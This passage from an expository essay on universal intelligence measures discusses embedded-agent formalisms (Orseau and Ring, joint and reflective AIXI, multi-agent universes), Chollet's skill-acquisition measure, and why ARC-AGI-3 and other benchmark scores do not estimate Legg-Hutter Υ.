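Orseau and Ring began by combining Υ with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which judges a program by how well it does on a particular machine. The program gets a fixed amount of time per step, such as 0.01 seconds, and a default action replaces any late answer. They also let the agent rewrite itself, so that at each step it chooses both an action and the policy it will use next.

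In the next stage, the agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the actual one. This already means that no agent can be as good as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that recognises its code, always gives it 0 and gives all other agents 1.

In the final stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent is now just a block of memory inside the environment. Let πₜ be the contents of this block at step t. The value of a sequence of contents is

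V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ μ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over all possible contents πₜ, and μ gives the probability that the environment produces each one. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the sequence is so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value V(π₁) among those no longer than a chosen number of bits. Without this limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long.

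The formula no longer includes actions, observations or rewards. It also omits the time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good agent has to detect and avoid them. Suppose one starting pattern has a 10% chance of losing its heart in each step and another has a 1% chance. If the weights start at 0.01 and shrink by 1% each step, the first pattern has a value of about 0.08 and the second about 0.50.

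### What is left of the agent

In this framework, only the starting program is clearly the agent. Once the environment begins to run it, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear. The heart may move away from its original cells, or the program may copy itself elsewhere. Orseau and Ring note that πₜ is then better understood as a window on whichever part of the environment the utility function examines, which could be all of it. They leave open what makes something the same agent over time and what it means for an agent to die.

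So V(π₁) scores a decision about what to put in the memory at the start. Orseau and Ring say that the only genuine choice belongs to whoever writes the starting program, and that even the programmers are part of the environment. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau answered the complaint that this loses the essence of agency. He agreed that the framework allows for stones as well as agents, but blamed the real world rather than the framework, since an AI that can split itself across many computers may not be identifiable as a single thing in reality either.

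Orseau thought the ordinary framework was still fairly safe in some conditions. It can handle a falling anvil that destroys a robot's sensors and limbs, since those can belong to the environment, but it can't handle damage to the part that computes the robot's decisions. For people, the framework works as long as we can treat the brain as unbreakable, ageless and unaffected by things like alcohol.

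Orseau and Ring present their formula as the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. It gives every starting program a score, but the score depends on μ, which now has to describe the whole universe, and they admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the framework offers no way to work out μ, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. If μ is instead a universal mixture, the scores again depend on the reference machine.

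The utility function matters just as much. If u rewards keeping a block of memory unchanged, a program that does nothing may get the top score. Υ avoids this by including many different goals, whereas V(π₁) scores every program on only one. V(π₁) seems to measure how well a starting program serves a given purpose in a given universe, which is what an engineer wants to know but isn't general intelligence.

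A builder would also have to deal with self-reference, which the formula leaves aside. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that use formal logic to reason about their own future versions. A naive agent of this kind can put off an important task forever, apparently justified each time by the expectation that a later version will do it. This procrastination paradox resembles Hutter's immortal agent, which always gains by waiting. Orseau and Ring answer that their definition simply picks the highest-scoring program, which will deal with self-reference as far as that is useful. This is enough for a definition, but it doesn't explain how to write such a program.

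### AIXI as part of its own world

Other researchers have studied how AIXI could come to regard itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the original AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to alter the player's mind. They set out to prove the common assumption that the most direct remedy, letting AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts, would fail.

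The modified agent, joint AIXI, treats the whole history as one sequence and predicts it with a universal mixture of programs that generate both actions and percepts. It plans by predicting which percepts are likely to follow each possible action.

In their simple test case, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the reward equals its choice. AIXI's ordinary mixture contains this environment, so AIXI soon learns the rule. If the environment has a weight of 1/1,000, for example, the mixture can give the correct reward a probability of one half or less at most nine times, because a tenth time would bring the probability of the whole reward sequence below that weight.

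Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, it never reliably assigns high probability to the reward matching the action it has just taken. Its hypotheses gain or lose weight partly according to how well they predict actions, so a hypothesis that predicts rewards incorrectly can still keep a high weight if it predicts actions well.

This result does not show that joint AIXI fails in practice, because the harmful sequences are incomputable and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the mixture's probabilities so that they add up to 1. Joint AIXI then eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to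 random environments but leave the question open.

Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, an earlier design by researchers at MIRI. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, and they include the agent's own behaviour, given the same oracle. Since a program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit, Wyeth and Hutter think this design could lead to a practical approximation of AIXI. The design's main weakness is that it assumes unlimited computing power, so its implications for self-improving agents are unclear.

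### Several agents in one universe

Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to worlds with several learning agents. They combine the agent and its environment into a single program, called a universe, that produces both the actions and the percepts. The agent has beliefs about which universe it is in and updates them after its own actions as well as its percepts, so its actions can be evidence about other agents.

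The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it matters whether an environment can depend on the agent. An agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In classical game theory, the agent should defect, because defecting brings a higher reward whatever the other player does. But an agent that knows it is facing a copy can reason that both will make the same choice, and cooperate because that gives it 0.6 instead of 0.2.

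Υ can't include this test because an ordinary environment can contain a particular program as the opponent, but not a copy of whichever agent is playing. An extended environment can, because it can run π to find the opponent's move. Cooperating with copies of itself would therefore raise an agent's score under Υ_ext.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that beliefs based on program length link an agent to its surroundings in this way for any reference machine. This happens because shared code needs to be described only once. If two agents run the same million-bit program, a universe containing both takes little more than a million bits to describe, while a universe containing two unrelated programs of that length would take about two million.

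To predict accurately, the agent needs a grain of truth, as AIQI does in Kim and Lee's work. Here, this means that its hypotheses must include the real universe, which contains the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues ensure this with reflective oracles or with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts the behaviour of programs that can query it. A reflective oracle may give arbitrary outputs for programs that never finish, a problem the inductor avoids. But agents using the inductor can query it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan infinitely far ahead, and they must all have the same prior. Neither device is computable, and all the agents have to use the same one.

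Under these conditions, agents that plan without a fixed limit eventually settle into a state where each does what is best according to its own beliefs, and almost nothing it experiences contradicts those beliefs. This state need not mean success, because any set of deterministic policies can form such a state if the agents have suitable beliefs. These beliefs work like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that an embedded agent may take a change in its own behaviour as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

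In this work, Wyeth and Hutter, like Meulemans and colleagues, offer a theory of how an ideal agent should learn and choose, but they don't propose a score for agents, whereas Υ_ext and Orseau and Ring's V(π₁) assign scores to given agents. One could turn the theory of Meulemans and colleagues into a measure by scoring each policy by its expected reward in their mixture of universes. Their ideal agent would then score highest by definition, as AIXI does under Υ. But the score would also give credit for actions that are only evidence of high reward. If universes in which the agent starts by going left also tend to give more reward, going left would raise its score even if it caused none of the extra reward.

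## Applying universal measures to current AI systems

Υ scores a policy, and a large language model is almost one. Given the record of an interaction, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program can translate that text into actions. But what the agent does also depends on the software around the model, called a harness, which controls how much of the history the model sees, which notes it can keep and how long it may reason before acting. Changing any of these changes the policy, and may change its score.

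A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it in the official harness, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in a Standard harness, where it could carry forward only notes it selected, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

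ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defends a single standard setup because it allows fair comparisons, while OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model. The definition of Υ supports OpenAI on this point, because each combination of model and harness is a separate agent with its own Υ. A harness that hides part of the history, for example, produces an agent with a worse memory. A claim about a model's Υ therefore has to specify the harness as well as the reference machine.

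### Trained models and learning algorithms

AIXI starts with an empty history, whereas a language model has already learned from enormous amounts of text. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a model's architecture and training procedure. The evaluation would then count rewards over the learner's whole lifetime, including the period when it makes its early mistakes. Comparing a trained model with AIXI would first require giving AIXI the same training data.

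Language-model training would probably do badly in a lifetime evaluation. It relies on a large collection of text, which most environments don't provide. A network with random initial weights would also act almost at random for a long time, and Υ counts rewards from the first cycle.

AIXI would treat the training data like any other history and adjust the weights of the environments to fit. In the toy case with three environments, suppose the data are much more likely in C than in A or B:

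| Environment | Weight before the data | Probability of the data | Weight after, rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

If the agents' values in each environment stay the same, the new weights raise the specialist's score from 0.125 to 0.91 and lower the generalist's from 0.45 to 0.23. The new scores measure how well an agent does in worlds like the one that produced its data, which is closer to what people want to know about a language model. But Υ uses the original weights, so knowledge of human affairs adds to a model's Υ only where it helps in environments that already had a substantial weight.

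Genewein and colleagues accept that a large network may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, even with the same data. But as the set of tasks grows towards all computable tasks, AIXI eventually does better.

A trained model can also be a learning algorithm, because it can learn from the history without changing its weights. Υ would count this kind of learning in full. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 this way. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, although none of its weights were trained on the test games.

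### Human-level and superhuman AI on the scale of Υ

Genewein and colleagues use Υ to ground two informal terms. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that does better than large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and an ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

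Because Υ is a continuous scale, they see no need for exact thresholds and assume only that AGI and ASI have significantly different scores. They also say that their use of the score "is not literal". It serves to show where increasingly broad sets of tasks would lead.

This caution seems right, because both terms refer to human tasks, which may have very little weight in Υ. Suppose there are a billion billion human tasks, or about 2^60, and the shortest program for each is at least 1,000 bits long. Their combined weight is then at most 2^(−940). A system could go from average to superhuman on all of them with almost no change in its Υ, unless the same abilities also helped it in simpler environments. Those abilities may well help, but nobody has measured how much. In generated environments, people did no better than Q-learning.

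### Limiting the measure to tasks of human interest

Genewein and colleagues suggest that readers who find the class of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". The limit could be hard, excluding all other tasks, or soft, keeping every computable task but giving more weight to those that matter to people.

Either limit would make the score more relevant, and a hard one could also leave a class small enough to test. But a hard limit invalidates many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, which apply to the class of all computable environments. If only some of those environments count, an agent that ignores the rest can score higher than AIXI. An agent built for the smaller class also has no guarantee outside it, because it gives every excluded environment a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. By contrast, an environment with a weight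 of 2^(−20) makes up for its low starting weight after 20 observations if each observation is twice as likely in it as in its rivals.

Universal measures matter because nobody knows what people will care about in the future. A list of useful tasks made in 1900 would not have included writing software.

One could avoid this problem with a soft limit, by choosing a reference machine on which environments that matter to people have short programs. The weights would still form a universal prior, so results that hold for every such prior would remain true. In practice, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. Leike and Hutter's theorems show that the choice of machine can reverse rankings, so choosing one openly for its relevance to people seems better than leaving its biases to chance.

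### Chollet's measure

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* measures efficiency in acquiring skills within a human scope of tasks. It divides what Υ treats as a single agent into an intelligent system, which learns, and a skill program, which the system produces. During a training phase, the intelligent system responds to situations from a task, receives feedback and produces a skill program, a frozen version of its abilities on that task. The skill program then faces new situations by itself. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. The paper attributes intelligence to the system and skill to the program.

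Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill θ on a task. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when it receives x as input. Chollet defines three quantities:

- Prior knowledge: P = [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] / K(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains.
- Experience: E = Σ [K(S | system) − K(S | system, new data)] / K(S), summed over all training steps. It counts only information that is relevant and new to the system. A slow learner accumulates more experience because it needs to receive the same information repeatedly.
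- Generalisation difficulty: G = K(S | initial system, T) / K(S), where T is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during training. It is the share of the solution that T and the initial system leave unexplained.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Training includes −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above 0". This rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and is labelled true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. Preparing for the unexpected can therefore require a longer program, which Chollet acknowledges may seem to conflict with Occam's razor.

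The intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)].

Here ω is the value we place on the task. The sum covers all training sequences C after which the system reaches skill θ, and p(C) is the probability of each. A system that succeeds only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

Suppose S has 1,000 bits and three systems all end up with it:

| System | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
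|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three systems are equally skilled, but the fast learner scores eight times as high as the well-prepared system. P + E is the same for both, because all 1,000 bits must come from one or the other. The well-prepared system scores lower because its developers left it little to work out, whereas Υ does not depend on where a system's skill comes from.

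A language model's training text counts as prior knowledge if the initial system is the trained model, and as experience if it is the untrained network. In either case, someone would have to work out how much of the text is relevant to each task. The formula is also incomputable, depends on a reference machine and requires someone to choose the values ω. Chollet concedes that it is generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, ideally what people are thought to be born with, such as the notions of objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. In his view, systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test. Read strictly, this rule would exclude every large language model.

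Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all we intuitively mean by the word. One reason for doubt is that an expert who has stopped learning but still solves hard problems every day might still seem intelligent.

### Objections to universal measures

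*On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that human intelligence is not universal. Chollet compares it to physical fitness, since a fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes but could not survive on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet concludes that a test should use human tasks as its reference. However, Υ doesn't assume that people are universal, so a mediocre human score would not refute the measure.

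Chollet also cites the no-free-lunch theorem. Υ avoids that result by weighting environments unequally, but weights based on an arbitrary machine may have little to do with the problems that occur in our universe.

His most fundamental objection is that the value of any set of tasks is subjective. He argues that we would not recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with ours. He therefore calls universal intelligence a "conceptually unsound" goal and considers a human frame of reference necessary. The dependence of Υ on the reference machine supports his view, since choosing a machine amounts to choosing which tasks matter. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for useful AI, but reply that restricting the class of worlds also requires strong assumptions. The objection seems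 convincing against using Υ as an engineering target but is weaker against using it as a definition, because a human scale excludes flies and chess engines, which a universal measure was meant to include.

The two approaches conflict most directly over practice. Chollet argues that with unlimited data, a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one can master any video game while hardly generalising. He therefore advises testers to avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. Although no table of practical size could cover all the environments in Υ, a test such as AIQ draws its programs by a published rule, so anyone can generate unlimited practice material. That rule also makes the average score an estimate of universal intelligence. A tester could reduce the problem by keeping the reference machine secret until after the test.

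### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed the original ARC test in 2019 to put these ideas into practice. It consists of puzzles in which the examinee infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an interactive successor, which is closer to the setting of Υ. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell, but it is not told the rules or the goal.

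The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If roughly the median tester who finished a level took h actions and the agent took a, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last in a five-level game. If an agent matches the human on the first three levels and fails the other two, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. This weighting addresses Hibbard's complaint that harder tasks count for less in Υ. Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, but it ignores prior knowledge and computing time, so the score covers only part of Chollet's formula.

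When the test appeared in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. ARC Prize found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

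These results are strong evidence that current models can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its goal and plan efficiently. They are weaker evidence of how the models acquired that ability. The official scores come from games that developers can't see and that differ from the public ones, which rules out simple memorisation. But *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could raise scores by training models on many similar synthetic games. The paper reports a suspicion that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions. In one case, Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

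### Why benchmark scores do not estimate Υ

An average of test results estimates a weighted sum only if the tester knows how likely each environment was to be selected. For ARC-AGI-3, nobody knows these probabilities, because a team of designers invented the games and then filtered them. The designers kept a game only if at least two out of ten people finished it and random play solved no level more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, in which case the games were probably too similar.

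These filters make each game more informative, but they exclude the trivial and very simple environments that have much of the weight in Υ. Adding more games of the same kind would not bring the average closer to Υ. The games also contribute almost nothing to Υ directly. If the shortest program for each of the 55 games behind the official scores is at least 10,000 bits long, perfect play in all of them adds at most 55 × 2^(−10,000). A high score is evidence of a high Υ only if the same abilities work in other environments, and the test does not measure whether they do.

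Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because the weight each skill gets depends on which tests happen to exist. Suppose model X scores 90% on a coding test and 50% on a puzzle test, while model Y scores 60% and 75%. X has the higher average, 70% to 67.5%. If someone publishes a second puzzle test with the same results, Y leads 70% to 63%, although neither model has changed.

Designers also choose tasks that are difficult for current systems. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new versions of its test, and Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for tracking progress, but it means the choice depends on the agents being tested. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure to avoid depending on other agents.

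A test that draws environments at random, as AIQ does, would not have these problems, and it may now be affordable for language models. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. At that price, AIQ's usual 10,000 programs would cost $3.4 million, but 400 would cost about $137,000. If the model's results had a standard deviation of 40 on AIQ's scale from −100 to 100, the standard error with 400 programs would be 2 points. The cost estimates assume that each program needs about as much computation as one ARC game, so trials would have to be far shorter than AIQ's longest, which run for 100,000 cycles.
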